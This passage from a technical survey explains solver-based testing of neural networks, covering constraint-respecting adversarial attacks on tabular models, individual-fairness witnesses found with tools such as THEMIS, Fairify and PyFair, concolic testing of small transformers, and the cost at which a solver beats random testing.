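| Relation between features | Every husband is male | husband ≤ male |

One-hot encoding gives each category its own input, set to 1 for the category that applies and 0 for the others. Without the third rule, a solver could return a person with 0.5 for nurse and 0.5 for plumber. Normalisation puts features on a similar scale before they enter the network. If the solver may choose any normalised value z, it could pick 0.3, which stands for 43.6 hours. The tester avoids this by keeping hours as an unknown and applying the whole-number rule to it. In the last row, husband and male are both 0 or 1, so the inequality forbids only husband = 1 with male = 0.

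Many other relations are just as easy to write. *Rule-adhering synthetic data* (2022) gives the rule that anyone in the Adult records with a doctorate is at least 25, which becomes age ≥ 25 × doctorate. It also notes that two of the columns both record the level of education, one as a label and the other as a number. All these constraints are linear, but the whole-number rules need an SMT solver or an integer-programming solver because basic linear programming can't handle them.

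If the constraints leave out a relation between attributes, the solver can produce impossible inputs. Biswas and Rajan took each attribute's range from the training data but let the attributes vary independently. In one part of their search, the solver could combine any of ten education labels with any of six education numbers. Each number belongs to only one label, so at most 6 of those 60 combinations can describe a real person. Learning this rule from examples isn't reliable either. *Synthesis Without Training* (2026) reports that one trained generator of artificial census records broke the rule in 61 per cent of its rows.

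### An attack that obeys the rules

Ben-Tov, Deutch and colleagues (2025), in *CaFA*, tested how well attacks work when they have to respect such rules. One task was to recognise phishing websites from features of the page. An ordinary gradient attack might set these features so that 100 per cent of a page's links are empty and 20 per cent lead to other sites, which is impossible for a real page.

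CaFA works in three stages. It first searches the training data for combinations of values that almost never occur and writes rules that forbid them. It then follows the gradient to alter an input and change the model's label, rounding features that must be whole numbers and keeping each one-hot category valid at every step. If the result breaks a rule, CaFA lets up to half of the features vary and uses an SMT solver to find values for them that satisfy every rule.

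*Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (2025), a review of the field, warns that incomplete rules let invalid examples through and badly specified ones can restrict the search too much. Ben-Tov and colleagues measured both errors on customer records from a Portuguese bank. They made fake records by breaking one of four known rules, such as "students are single and at most 35", and counted how many the mined rules caught.

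| Mined rules | Real customers accepted | Fake records caught |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.1% | 7.1% |
| 5,000 | 88.3% | 75.1% |
| 3.5 million | 14.4% | 100% |

They used the middle set, which still rejects more than one in ten real customers. Even the handwritten rule about students is false for 0.2 per cent of the customers. A solver constrained by that rule can't find failures that affect a married student.

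On the phishing data, only 3.3 per cent of the examples from an ordinary gradient attack satisfied rules from an earlier method. When the attack could use a solver to repair its examples, all of them satisfied the rules and the network still misclassified 67.1 per cent, compared with 87.6 per cent for CaFA. Ben-Tov and colleagues then tried to rebuild 11 real phishing pages by hand according to the attack's instructions, and got about 55 per cent past the network. In this trial, the mined rules gave no advantage over changing as few features as possible, because the mining had missed subtle relations between different kinds of links.

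### What counts as an unfair decision

To state unfairness as a constraint, the tester divides each input into protected attributes p, such as sex, race or age, and the remaining attributes n. An unfairness witness is a pair of valid inputs (p, n) and (p′, n) with

p ≠ p′ and C(p, n) ≠ C(p′, n)

where C is the label that the classifier returns. A classifier is individually fair in this sense if it has no witness.

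Suppose a network with one neuron decides whether to approve loans. It receives the applicant's weekly working hours x, a whole number from 1 to 100, and a protected attribute a, which is 0 or 1. It computes h = ReLU(x + 2a − 50) and approves the loan if h is positive. An applicant who works 49 hours gets the loan if a = 1 but not if a = 0, so these two inputs are a witness. The same is true at 50 hours. At every other value of x, the decision is the same for both values of a.

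Real data makes the definition harder to apply, because other attributes depend on the protected one. In *FairLay-ML*, Yu, Carreon and colleagues (2024) tested the record of a married man listed as "male" and "husband". Changing only his sex produced a female husband, and the predicted income fell from above $50,000 to below it, which looked like a witness. When they also changed "husband" to "wife", the prediction went back above $50,000. They judged 100 such tests by hand and found that changing sex alone gave a false alarm in 20.4 per cent of the cases without real discrimination and missed 27.5 per cent of the cases with it.

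Adding the rule "every husband is male" removes the false alarm, but it also leaves no one to compare a husband with, because the definition changes sex while holding "husband" fixed. The solver would report no witness for any husband, however badly the network treats married women. The alternative is to let dependent attributes change along with the protected one, as *Fairness Invariants* (2026) does. Someone then has to decide which attributes count as dependent, because a solver can't determine that.

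The definition also misses discrimination through proxies. *FlipTest* (2019) gives the example of a hiring model whose only inputs are hair length and work experience. A test can't flip gender because it isn't an input, but the model can still treat women differently based on hair length. *FlipTest* handles this by matching each woman in the data with a comparable man.

### Random search for witnesses

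THEMIS, a tool by Galhotra, Brun and Meliou, searches for witnesses at random. The user supplies the program and the values each attribute can take. THEMIS draws an input uniformly from all the combinations, tries the other values of the protected attributes, and records whether the decision changes. The causal discrimination score is the share of inputs for which the decision changes. For the loan network, the score is 2 per cent, because the decision changes for 2 of the 100 possible values of x.

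After r tests, of which a share p showed discrimination, THEMIS computes the margin of error as

z·√(p(1 − p)/r)

where z is 1.96 for 95 per cent confidence. It stops when the margin is small enough. For a score of 13 per cent and a margin of 5 percentage points, this takes about 174 tests. The formula is misleading when THEMIS finds nothing, because p is then zero and so is the margin. The rule of three gives a more honest answer, which after 1,000 clean tests is a score of at most about 0.3 per cent.

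Galhotra and colleagues tested 20 programs that make financial decisions, 12 of them designed to avoid discrimination. Some of those 12 still discriminated, in the worst case against 98 per cent of the inputs in one part of the domain.

Uniform sampling gives a nurse who works 3 hours a week the same weight as one who works 40. *Latent Imitator* (2023) argues that tests should follow the patterns of the real population because such tests are more likely to reveal unfairness that people encounter. THEMIS can also score inputs that the user chooses to represent real applicants. If a tenth of the applicants in the loan example work 49 or 50 hours, the score for that population is 10 per cent rather than 2 per cent.

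AEQUITAS, introduced in *Automated Directed Fairness Testing* (Udeshi, Arora and Chattopadhyay, 2018), starts with the same kind of random search but adds feedback. Once it finds a discriminatory input, it changes one unprotected attribute at a time by +1 or −1, on the assumption that the classifier treats similar people similarly. In the loan example, a step from 49 to 50 hours gives a second discriminatory input. The most directed version also learns which attributes and directions of change tend to produce more of them. On six classifiers trained on census data, up to 70 per cent of the inputs AEQUITAS generated were discriminatory.

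That figure doesn't measure how common discrimination is, because the tool is designed to keep searching near discriminatory inputs it has already found. To estimate that, Udeshi and colleagues go back to uniform sampling and average the results of many batches. They also say that the initial random search will find a discriminatory input with very high probability if one exists. This is true if 1 per cent of inputs are discriminatory, because 300 tests then give a 95 per cent chance of finding one, but it is not true if the share is one in a billion.

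### Borrowing a path from a decision tree

Random inputs often repeat each other, since many of them follow the same path through the model. Agarwal, Lohia and colleagues (2018), in *Automated Test Generation to Detect Individual Discrimination in AI Models*, wanted to use symbolic execution to avoid this, but without access to the model's weights. (A later version appeared as Aggarwal, Lohia and colleagues (2019), in *Black box fairness testing of machine learning models*.) Their solution was to build a substitute for the path:

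1. They take a person from the training data and try every value of the protected attributes to see whether the decision changes.
2. They run the model on many small variations of this person and fit a decision tree to the answers. A decision tree is a series of simple tests, such as "is the loan longer than 24 months?", that ends in a label.
3. They read off the tests that lead to this person's label and treat them as a path condition. Each test has a confidence score.
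4. They reverse one of the conditions and use a solver to find a person who meets the new set.
5. They run the model on the new person and repeat.

The fourth step has two versions. The undirected search reverses a high-confidence condition and drops the ones after it, to reach a different part of the model. If the method has just found discrimination, it uses the directed search instead, which reverses a low-confidence condition and keeps all the others. This should produce another person whom the model treats the same way.

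The paper compares the method with THEMIS on 12 combinations of dataset and protected attribute, with up to about 1,000 distinct tests for each, after removing duplicate tests that THEMIS had been counting. On average, 30.3 per cent of the method's tests revealed discrimination, compared with 6.4 per cent for THEMIS. The paper describes this as 3.72 times more successful tests, which means 4.7 times as many.

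Little of the gain comes from exploring new paths. Of the 3,638 discriminatory tests in the results, 3,575 came from the directed search, 59 from the training data, and only 4 from the undirected search. The method is therefore closer to AEQUITAS, which also collects more cases around the first one, than to the concolic testing of ordinary programs. Each tool found at least one case of discrimination in 11 of the 12 combinations. The models were logistic regressions, which are much simpler than neural networks.

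The tree only approximates the model. A person who meets the reversed conditions takes a different path through the tree, but not necessarily through the model, and the next tree may contain different conditions even for a similar person. If the solver finds that no person meets a set of conditions, that result applies to the tree and may not hold for the model. The witnesses are reliable because Agarwal and colleagues run the real model on both people.

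Later tests have been less favourable to this method. *Quantitative Verification of Fairness in Tree Ensembles* (2025) presents BoxQTE, a tool that works out exactly which inputs are discriminatory for models made of many decision trees. On average, BoxQTE found 654 times as many cases as THEMIS, a random search tool, found in an hour, and 1,714 times as many as the 2018 symbolic method. The symbolic method therefore probably did worse than random search on those models when both had the same time. Zhao, Toda and Kitamura (2024) still sample from an approximate tree. In *Approximation-guided Fairness Testing through Discriminatory Space Analysis*, they report that their newer version is 3.42 times as efficient as ExpGA, the best earlier tool of its kind.

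### Solving for both people at once

A tester who has the weights can write the whole definition as a formula. Fairify, the tool that Biswas and Rajan built, encodes two copies of the network and joins four conditions with "and":

- every attribute of both people is within its range
- the unprotected attributes of the two people are equal
- the protected attributes differ
- one copy's final score is positive and the other's is negative

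The tester can easily change these conditions. For example, replacing "equal" with "within 5 years" for age makes the fairness requirement stricter, because more pairs of people count as similar.

Biswas and Rajan first gave the full formula to an SMT solver, which settled only one of their 25 networks in 30 hours. Fairify makes the problem smaller by dividing the inputs into regions and removing from each region's problem the neurons that are always off there. In the loan example, if x is between 1 and 40, the sum inside the neuron is at most 40 + 2 − 50 = −8, so the neuron is off for everyone in this region. Nobody there gets a loan, so there is no witness. With 30 minutes per network, Fairify found witnesses in 19 of the 25. With another hour and smaller regions, it found witnesses in three of the other six. Fairify did not prove any of the 25 networks fair.

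In *Concolic Testing on Individual Fairness of Neural Network Models*, Huang, Hong and Yu (2025) approached the same problem with PyCT, a concolic testing tool for Python programs. In the simpler version, PyCT takes one person, holds the unprotected attributes fixed, and solves for protected values that send the network down a new path. If the search finds nothing, that result applies only to that person. In the loan example, it would find nothing for someone who works 30 hours.

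Their second tool, PyFair, lets the unprotected attributes vary as well. It combines two copies of the network into one larger network with the inputs (p, n, p′), so that both copies share n. Let W_P be the columns of the first weight matrix that multiply the protected attributes, and W_N the columns that multiply the others. The first layer of the combined network has the matrix

```
[ W_P   W_N   0   ]
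[ 0     W_N   W_P ]
```

The zero in the top row keeps the second person's protected attributes out of the first copy, and the zero in the bottom row does the reverse. Every later layer with weights W has the matrix

```
[ W   0 ]
[ 0   W ]
```

so the copies never mix until the end, where a final step returns 1 if their labels differ and 0 if they agree. For the loan network, the first matrix has the rows (2, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 2), and both biases are −50. On the input (1, 49, 0), the two sums are 1 and −1. One copy approves the loan and the other refuses it, so the combined network returns 1.

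By the equivalence theorem, the original classifier has a witness if and only if the combined network returns 1 on some valid input with p ≠ p′. This holds because a witness (p, n) and (p′, n) gives the combined input (p, n, p′), on which the labels differ, and any combined input with that result splits back into a witness. An ordinary concolic tester can therefore search for unfairness between two people by testing a single network.

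If the tester doesn't require a and a′ to each be 0 or 1, a solver might return invalid inputs such as a = 1, x = 49 and a′ = 0.4, where the second person belongs to no group.

If the search ends without a witness, it proves that none exists under three conditions:

1. The formulas describe the network's decisions and the valid inputs exactly.
2. The solver always gives a correct answer for formulas of that kind.
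3. The search has covered every path that some valid input can take, and on each one the two labels always agree.

A search that runs out of time fails the third condition, however many paths it has covered. Meeting this condition takes a lot of computation, because two copies of the network have twice as many ReLUs as one, which squares the maximum number of activation patterns. The proof also applies to exact arithmetic, not to the rounded numbers a computer uses.

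### Results on 25 networks

Huang, Hong and Yu used the same 25 networks as Biswas and Rajan. They ran the single-person search on up to 1,500 seed inputs per network, using 30 parallel processes.

| Search | Longest run | Networks with a witness |
|---|---|---|
| Fairify | 30 minutes | 19 of 25 |
| Fairify, with a second attempt | 1 hour | 22 of 25 |
| PyCT, one person at a time | 17 hours | 23 of 25 |
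| PyFair, several protected attributes | 11 hours | 15 of 17 |

The usual comparison is 23 successes to Fairify's 19, but the time limits were very different. Three of the 23 took longer than Fairify's 30-minute limit, including one that took ten hours, so the score under that limit would have been 20 to 19. The two-person search is also not always faster. On one network it took more than 11 hours to find a witness, even though it could vary two protected attributes, while the single-person search found one in 34 seconds by varying only sex.

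The single-person search can fail, as it did on GC4, a network with 24 neurons that rates credit risk. PyCT tried all 1,500 seeds over more than 14 hours and found no witness. It asked the solver for 15,000 alternative paths, and none was possible, so changing these applicants' sex could not switch any of the neurons that PyCT tried to switch. PyFair also found nothing in half an hour. Fairify divided the inputs into 201 regions, settled every one in about a second on average, and found witnesses in 2 of them. Searching from existing people works badly when the unfair region is far from all of them, and Huang and colleagues suggest that their seeds may not have been diverse enough. Together, the tools found witnesses in 24 of the 25 networks.

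To test whether PyFair can prove fairness, every weight leading out of the age input was set to zero in the five credit-risk networks. The age input then can't affect the decision, so all five are fair with respect to age. PyFair proved this for two of them within the 30-minute limit, one in 40 seconds and the other in 1,798 seconds, two seconds short of the limit. These were the smallest networks, with 23 and 24 neurons, and the three that PyFair couldn't settle had between 64 and 138. This is an easy test because anyone can confirm the answer by looking at the weights, and a network that is fair for a less obvious reason may well be harder. A network with those weights set to zero can still discriminate by age through a proxy.

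### How many people does a witness affect?

A single witness proves that a classifier is not individually fair, but it doesn't show how often the classifier is unfair. In the loan example, the witness at 49 hours would be the same if the network also discriminated at every other value of x.

Random sampling estimates how often a network is unfair, which a single witness can't show. Huang, Hong and Yu estimated each network's bias by drawing 100 people from the dataset, randomly changing each person's protected attribute, and repeating this 100 times. For four of the networks that predict whether a bank's customers will open a deposit account, BM1 to BM4, the estimate was 0 per cent. The solver still found a witness in each, in one case after trying only 13 people. Both results can be true because, by the rule of three, 10,000 draws without a changed decision mean only that a random change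 of age alters the decision for fewer than about 3 customers in 10,000. The solver can search for an age that changes the decision instead of picking one at random. If the tester's rules are incomplete, a witness may also depend on a value outside the intended data, so somebody should check the witness before calling the network unfair.

Retraining can also reduce the sampled bias without removing every witness. Huang, Hong and Yu tested an income classifier with a sampled bias of 9.33 per cent and three copies retrained with other researchers' methods to reduce it. Those methods use the gradient to find discriminatory inputs and add some of them to the training data with corrected labels. The bias fell to 2.61, 1.24 and 1.00 per cent, but PyFair found a witness in every copy. Checking only for witnesses would therefore miss the improvement, even though the best copy was unfair about a ninth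 as often as the original. The sampled bias shows the improvement but provides no example of the remaining unfairness to examine.

*FairQuant* (2024) offers a measure between a single witness and a complete proof. Like Fairify, it divides the inputs into regions. It then adds up the regions where it can prove that every decision is fair, which gives a guaranteed minimum such as "fair for at least 80 per cent of all inputs". Unlike an estimate from a sample, this figure has no margin of error. However, it is a share of possible inputs, not of actual applicants. If the loan network is provably fair for 98 of the 100 possible working weeks but unfair at 50 hours, a bank whose applicants mostly work 50 hours would still treat most of them unfairly.

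## Does the method work on transformers?

The solvers in the previous sections mostly handled networks made of weighted sums and ReLUs. Transformers, the design behind today's language models and many image classifiers, add an operation called attention, which most solvers can't handle exactly. Concolic testing can still find failures in small transformers if the tool simplifies attention and then checks each answer on the real network. Because of the simplification, failing to find a failure doesn't prove that none exists.

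### Why attention is hard for a solver

A transformer divides its input into tokens, such as words or pixels, and represents each one as a list of numbers. An attention layer lets every token take in information from the others. It first computes three new lists for each token, called the query q, the key k and the value v, using ordinary weighted sums. It then combines them:

score(t, u) = (q_t · k_u) / √d

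weight(t, u) = exp(score(t, u)) / (sum of exp(score(t, w)) over all tokens w)

output(t) = sum of weight(t, u) × v_u over all tokens u

The dot means multiplying two lists position by position and adding the products, and d is the length of each list. The second line is a softmax, so each token's weights are positive and add up to 1.

Queries and keys both depend on the input, so the scores contain products of unknowns. The softmax then adds exponentials, and the last line multiplies again. A ReLU network becomes linear once the tool fixes its activation pattern, but attention has no such pattern, so its formulas stay nonlinear even on a single path. *Vertex-Softmax* (2026) says transformers remain harder to verify than other networks because of softmax attention.

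*Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (2024) proves that for one expressive class of transformers, no program can always decide whether some input sequence makes the transformer accept. If the input length is limited, the question is decidable but still very hard.

One way to avoid the exponentials is to train a network that doesn't use them. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) replaces softmax with sparsemax, which gives similar weights. With two tokens, let g be the first token's score minus the second's. The first token's weight is (1 + g)/2 when g is between −1 and 1, 0 when g is lower, and 1 when g is higher. A solver can treat these three cases as branches, much as it does for a ReLU. But the scores still contain products of unknowns, and *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026) notes that exact reasoning about sparsemax transformers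 scales less well than approximate methods. This approach also doesn't help a tester whose transformer already uses softmax.

### Replacing exponentials with constants

The other way is to keep the network and approximate the exponentials. *Constraint-based Adversarial Example Synthesis* (Yu, Chi and Chen, 2024) does this for recurrent networks, which read a sequence one step at a time and carry a list of numbers from each step to the next. It extends PyCT, the concolic tester that Huang and colleagues later used to look for unfair decisions.

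Recurrent networks usually contain tanh or sigmoid functions, which use exponentials. PyCT replaces each exponential with its value in the current run, just as a concolic tester for ordinary programs replaces y × y when its solver can't multiply unknowns. But tanh has no branches, so PyCT would have few conditions to reverse. Yu and colleagues therefore added artificial ones. Their code for tanh checks whether the argument is zero, at least 3, or at most −3, and computes the same function in every case. In their example, the argument is 1.028 + 0.1x and the seed has x = −0.8. Reversing the outcome of the zero check gives x = −10.28. The label stayed the same, so the search continued from there.

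The tests used two small networks that read a handwritten digit row by row: a simple recurrent network and an LSTM, a recurrent network with extra gates that control what it remembers. Each had about 2,000 to 3,000 parameters (weights and biases). When allowed to change one pixel, PyCT changed the label of 1 per cent of the images. With up to 32 pixels, it changed 62 per cent on the simple network and 60 per cent on the LSTM. Those figures depend on choosing the pixels by their SHAP values, which estimate how much each input contributed to the label. With randomly chosen pixels, the rates were 12 and 2 per cent.

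PyCT never changed a label when tested on a larger LSTM, which classifies film reviews and has 53,301 parameters. The LSTM's input is a sequence of 500 words, each represented by 32 numbers. With one of those 16,000 numbers free to vary, a single symbolic run took about 15 minutes on average. With ten free, it took nearly six hours, and with 100 free, no run finished within 12 hours.

### Attention as an ordinary program

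A version of PyCT for transformers followed in 2025, and its developers revised it in 2026. PyCT can only follow ordinary Python code, but transformers normally run on specialised libraries, so the developers rewrote attention with plain lists, loops and arithmetic.

Most of the branches in the rewritten attention code come from how programs compute softmax. The exponential of a large score can exceed the largest number a computer can store, so the program first subtracts the highest score in the row from every score, which leaves the weights unchanged. To find the highest score, a loop compares each score with the highest one so far. Each comparison is an if-statement that PyCT can reverse, in effect by using the solver to look for an input that makes some other token score higher.

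These branches differ from those of a ReLU, because the network's formula changes when a ReLU turns on but stays the same when one softmax score overtakes another. The comparisons still help a tester, because they separate inputs on which a token draws mostly on one neighbour from inputs on which it draws mostly on another.

The developers illustrate this with a toy transformer that has two tokens, each a single number. The seed input is (2, 1), and the network gives it the label 9. PyCT makes the first number symbolic and calls it v. Leaving out the division by √2, which doesn't affect any comparison, the scores are:

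| | Score for token 1 | Score for token 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row of token 1 | 3v² + 6v + 3 | 6v + 6 |
| Row of token 2 | 6v + 6 | 12 |

At v = 2, the first row is 27 and 18, and the second is 18 and 12, so token 1 has the highest score in both. PyCT can reverse either comparison. Suppose it keeps the first and reverses the second. The new path condition is then

3v² + 6v + 3 ≥ 6v + 6 and 12 > 6v + 6

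The first part requires v to be at least 1 or at most −1, and the second requires it to be below 1, so v must be at most −1. The solver may return v = −3. PyCT runs the original network on (−3, 1) and gets the label 8, which confirms the change.

The same example shows why this last run is necessary. At the seed, token 2 puts 98.6 per cent of its attention weight on token 1. At v = −3, token 2 puts almost all of its weight on itself. PyCT has replaced the exponentials with constants, so its formulas for everything after the softmax still use the weights from the seed run. The first number in token 2's output is its weight on token 1 times (v + 1), plus its weight on itself times 2. With the old weights, the formula gives −1.94 at v = −3, but the real network computes 2.00. A later path condition can therefore make the solver return an unsuitable input, or have no solution when a suitable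 input exists.

The solver's formula also requires only a new branch, not a different label, and PyCT compares the labels afterwards. Guo and colleagues criticise concolic testers for this kind of aim, arguing that activating new neurons captures only a shallow part of a network's behaviour. *Unraveling the Efficacy of Neuron Coverage Criteria on Testing Large Language Models* (2026) found that neuron coverage can help expose errors in transformer language models, but that how well it works varies with the setting.

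### Five hundred attempts with one free number

The developers tested PyCT on five classifiers for CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs. Three were compact transformers, and two were conventional image networks, ResNet18 and VGG16. For each network, they took the first 100 test images and let PyCT change one colour value of one pixel in each. Influence scores based on SHAP determined which value. PyCT had 900 seconds per image.

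They compared it with differential evolution, a search that combines candidate changes into new ones and keeps those that work best. Differential evolution had the same limits on time and on how much of the image it could change, but it had access only to the network's outputs.

| Network | Parameters | Labels changed by differential evolution | Labels changed by PyCT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, one layer | 395,609 | 4 | 46 |
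| Transformer, two layers | 396,769 | 8 | 54 |
| Transformer, eight blocks | 108,262 | 9 | 40 |
| ResNet18 | 11,183,562 | 21 | 85 |
| VGG16 | 14,995,146 | 33 | 75 |

In total, PyCT changed the label in 300 of 500 cases, and differential evolution in 75. PyCT alone succeeded in 236 cases and differential evolution alone in 11, so the difference doesn't come from a few unusual images.

PyCT did best on the two largest networks, but its earlier version could not handle the film-review LSTM, which has far fewer parameters. The number of parameters is therefore a poor predictor of how much computation concolic testing needs. That depends more on how many operations involve the free numbers and how long their formulas become. The one-layer transformer treats each of the 1,024 pixels as a token, so finding the highest score in every row takes just over a million comparisons per set of attention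 weights. With one number free, only about 2,000 of these comparisons necessarily involve an unknown. The newer version also limits how large its symbolic formulas can grow.

Not every label change in the table is a new error, because the developers didn't remove images that a network had already misclassified. On those images, a change could correct the label. The results measure how easily one number can change the classifier's label, which is a weaker finding than 300 mistakes on images it had classified correctly.

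The unsuccessful runs don't show that the other images are safe either. The average run on the two-layer transformer took 272 seconds. That average would have been at least 414 seconds if all 46 unsuccessful runs had used their full 900 seconds, so at least 16 of them must have stopped early. The tool stops early when it has no more branches to try or reaches a limit other than time. Neither rules out a label change, because the tool's formulas are approximate and it may have skipped long paths.

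### Solving compared with random values

Comparing PyCT with differential evolution doesn't fully isolate what the solver adds, because PyCT also used influence scores to choose which number to change. The developers therefore tested the two-layer transformer with random values for a number chosen in the same way. These changed the label in only 1 to 5 per cent of 100 tests. When PyCT used the solver, with a limit of 1,800 seconds per image, it changed the label for 40 to 60 per cent of the images, depending on the order in which it tried the branches. Choosing a good number to change therefore doesn't explain the result by itself.

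This is the closest comparison of solving with random testing on a transformer, but it doesn't give both methods the same computing time. Testing one random value takes one run of the network, while the solver may take many minutes. If a random value has a 3 per cent chance of changing the label, the formula for random tests gives a 95 per cent chance of finding one that does in about 100 tries. But the 1 to 5 per cent figure is an average, and on some images the values that work may lie in a very narrow range or not exist.

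When only one number is free, the tester can try every value instead of sampling at random. An ordinary image file stores each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so this takes 256 runs. Doing the same for all 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image, one at a time, takes about 786,000 runs, which is feasible for a small network on fast hardware. A solver might also find values between the whole numbers, but the image file couldn't store them. Trying every value becomes impractical once several numbers can vary together. Ten free numbers have about 10^24 combinations, so a test with that many would be a better measure of the solver's value.

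The developers also didn't compare PyCT with a gradient attack, which would have been a natural comparison because both methods need access to the network's weights. For networks whose layers don't form a simple chain, PyCT already uses the gradient to calculate its influence scores. It multiplies the rate at which the label's score changes with a neuron's value by the difference between that value and its average over 30 background images.

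### Influence or shorter paths?

PyCT usually has many branches waiting, and the order in which it tries them affects how soon it succeeds. The transformer version gives each one a priority:

priority = (1 − α) · log10(|s| + 10^−12) − α · log10(L + 1)

Here s is the influence score at the position where the branch occurs, and L is the length of the path so far. The tiny constant avoids taking the logarithm of zero. When α is 0, only influence counts, and when α is 1, only path length counts.

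Suppose one branch has an influence of 0.1 and a path length of 999, and another has an influence of 0.001 and a path length of 9. With α = 0, their priorities are −1 and −3, so PyCT tries the more influential branch first. With α = 0.6, their priorities are −2.2 and −1.8, so PyCT tries the branch with the shorter path first.

The developers compared several values of α on the two-layer transformer, as well as a plain queue that takes branches in the order PyCT found them:

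| Order of branches | Labels changed, out of 100 | Median time | Median path length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain queue | 56 | 468 s | 746 |
| Influence only (α = 0) | 40 | 1,800 s | 1,029 |
| Both (α = 0.6) | 60 | 230 s | 285 |
| Path length only (α = 1) | 60 | 239 s | 258 |

Most of the gain from the developers' ranking may come from preferring short paths. The ranking raised the number of successes from 56 to 60 and halved the median time, but ranking by path length alone changed just as many labels in nearly the same median time. Ranking by influence alone did much worse than the plain queue, probably because influential branches often lie deep in the network, where the formulas are long.

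Adding influence to path length lowered the mean time from 829 to 799 seconds (about 4 per cent). These times exclude the time spent computing the influence scores, which the developers didn't record, so even this small saving might disappear. They also chose α = 0.6 using the same 100 images they then used to compare PyCT with differential evolution. That probably mattered little, since every value of α from 0.6 to 1 gave 60 successes.

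The halved median is less impressive than it sounds, because a few extra successes can move the median a long way. The median of 100 runs lies between the 50th and 51st fastest, and with 56 or 60 successes, those runs are among the slowest successful ones. Successful searches with α = 0.6 typically took only about 38 seconds.

Short paths also worked better in the earlier tests on recurrent networks. Yu and colleagues compared a queue, which starts with the earliest branches and so gives the solver shorter formulas, with a stack, which starts with the deepest. The queue changed 62 per cent of the labels on the simple recurrent network and 60 per cent on the LSTM, while the stack changed 9 and 4 per cent. On one of their two small convolutional networks, however, the stack did better, changing 87 per cent of the labels compared with the queue's 53 per cent.

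These experiments suggest that influence scores are more useful for choosing which inputs to free than which branch to try next. On the two recurrent networks that read digits, choosing pixels by influence raised the success rate at least fivefold. On an LSTM trained to follow a simple share-trading rule, it raised the rate from about 61 to 97 per cent.

### Other symbolic methods for sequences

PyCT changes the numbers in a sequence but can't make it longer or shorter. Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2025) avoid this limit in *Synthesis and Verification of Register Automata over Data Sequences* by testing a simpler model in place of the network. They train a register automaton, a machine with a few states and a few memory slots, to imitate the classifier. The automaton can store an earlier number and compare later ones with it, so it can recognise, for example, a share price whose peaks and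 troughs keep rising.

An exact algorithm then looks for a nearby sequence, of any length, that changes the automaton's output. If it finds one, Hong and colleagues run the network on that sequence. If the network's label changes too, they have found a real failure. Otherwise, the result may help improve the automaton. The method needs only the network's outputs, so it works on both LSTMs and transformers. As with the decision trees in the section on fairness, a proof about the substitute doesn't carry over to the original. When the algorithm finds no failure, the tester gets only a statistical guarantee that the automaton agrees with the network and that its outputs are stable on typical inputs. The algorithm's running time grows exponentially with the number of memory slots.

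Lin and Hong (2026) try to prove that no failure exists, working directly on the recurrent network, in *Robustness Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks with Abstraction Refinement*. They calculate a guaranteed range for each score. If the ranges are too wide to settle the question, they pick an influential neuron whose input could be positive or negative and treat the two cases separately. With 64 ReLU neurons and images cut into sequences of 8 steps, this gave a proof for 32 of the 50 images for which the ranges alone were inconclusive. With 32 steps, it gave a proof for only 12 of 50, because errors in the ranges build up from one step to the next.

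Huang, Wei and colleagues (2026) have made such ranges tighter for transformers, especially in deeper networks, in *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification*. But *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) still describes transformer verification as little studied.

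## When is a solver worth its cost?

Several of the experiments described so far gave the solver much more computing time than the methods it was compared with. DeepConcolic, for example, could run for up to 12 hours, while DeepXplore finished in seconds. A tester with a fixed amount of computing time needs to know whether a minute of solving will find more failures than a minute of quick tests.

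### The break-even point

Suppose a random test costs c seconds and finds a failure with probability p. The first failure then takes 1/p tests on average, so random search costs c/p seconds. If a solver call costs S seconds and always succeeds, the solver is cheaper when S < c/p, which means

p < c/S

If a random test takes 1 millisecond and a solver call takes 60 seconds, one call takes as long as 60,000 tests. The break-even failure rate is therefore one input in 60,000, or about 1.7 × 10^−5, and random testing is faster on average above that rate. In the two-neuron network, about 22 per cent of the permitted values of x1 fail, so random testing needs about five tries to find a failure. At the same speed, it would need about 50 days to find the failure in the C program that aborts on one input in 2^32.

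A solver call may also fail because the path it tries has no solution or it runs out of time. If each call tries a new path and succeeds with probability q, the solver needs 1/q calls on average, and the break-even point drops to qc/S. With q = 0.1, it is 1.7 × 10^−6.

Parallel hardware lowers the break-even point further. If a graphics processor runs 1,000 tests in one millisecond, the average time per test is a microsecond and the break-even point is 1.7 × 10^−8. Solver calls for different images can also run in parallel, but a single difficult call is hard to split between many processors.

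The main obstacle to using the formula is that the tester doesn't know p. By the rule of three, the tester needs 3S/c tests without a failure to show with 95 per cent confidence that p is below c/S. At c seconds each, these tests take 3S seconds, so finding out whether the solver is worth using takes as long as three solver calls.

The formula also includes only the work needed to find a failure. If there are no failures, random testing never ends, whereas a solver may be able to prove that there are none.

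### When random testing beats systematic testing

Böhme and Paul asked a related question about ordinary programs in *A Probabilistic Analysis of the Efficiency of Automated Software Testing* (2015). They divided the inputs into groups in which either every input reveals the same error or none reveals an error. A random tester draws inputs uniformly and may hit the same group many times. An idealised systematic tester takes exactly one input from each group, in random order, but takes r times as long per test.

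Their first goal is to test groups that together contain a share x of all inputs. With k groups of equal size, n random tests reach a share of about 1 − e^(−n/k). Random testing therefore needs about −k·ln(1 − x) tests, while the systematic tester needs kx tests that each take r times as long. The systematic tester is faster only if

r < −ln(1 − x)/x

This limit is 2.6 for a share of 90 per cent and 4.65 for 99 per cent. For groups of any size, Böhme and Paul derive a looser limit of 1/(e·x·(1 − x)), where e is about 2.718. Under the looser limit, if a random test takes 10 milliseconds and the goal is 90 per cent, a systematic test must take less than 41 milliseconds. At 99 per cent, the looser limit allows a systematic test to take up to 37 times as long as a random test, but in their simulations the true break-even point never exceeded 7 times as long.

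The number of groups doesn't appear in either limit, so if the time to analyse a program grows with its size, random testing will reach the goal first on any large enough program.

Böhme and Paul's second goal is to find as many errors, or exercise as many paths, as possible in a given time. In their example, a program has a million paths, and a random input takes the rarest one with probability 10^−8. A random test takes 10 milliseconds, and the tester has an hour. They calculate that symbolic execution is worth choosing only if it takes less than about a second per path.

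An hour allows 360,000 random tests, which together have about a 0.36 per cent chance of reaching a given path of probability 10^−8. If all million paths were that rare, random testing would exercise about 3,600 of them, or one per second. If the paths were equally likely instead, it would exercise about 302,000, and symbolic execution would have to take less than 12 milliseconds per path to exercise more.

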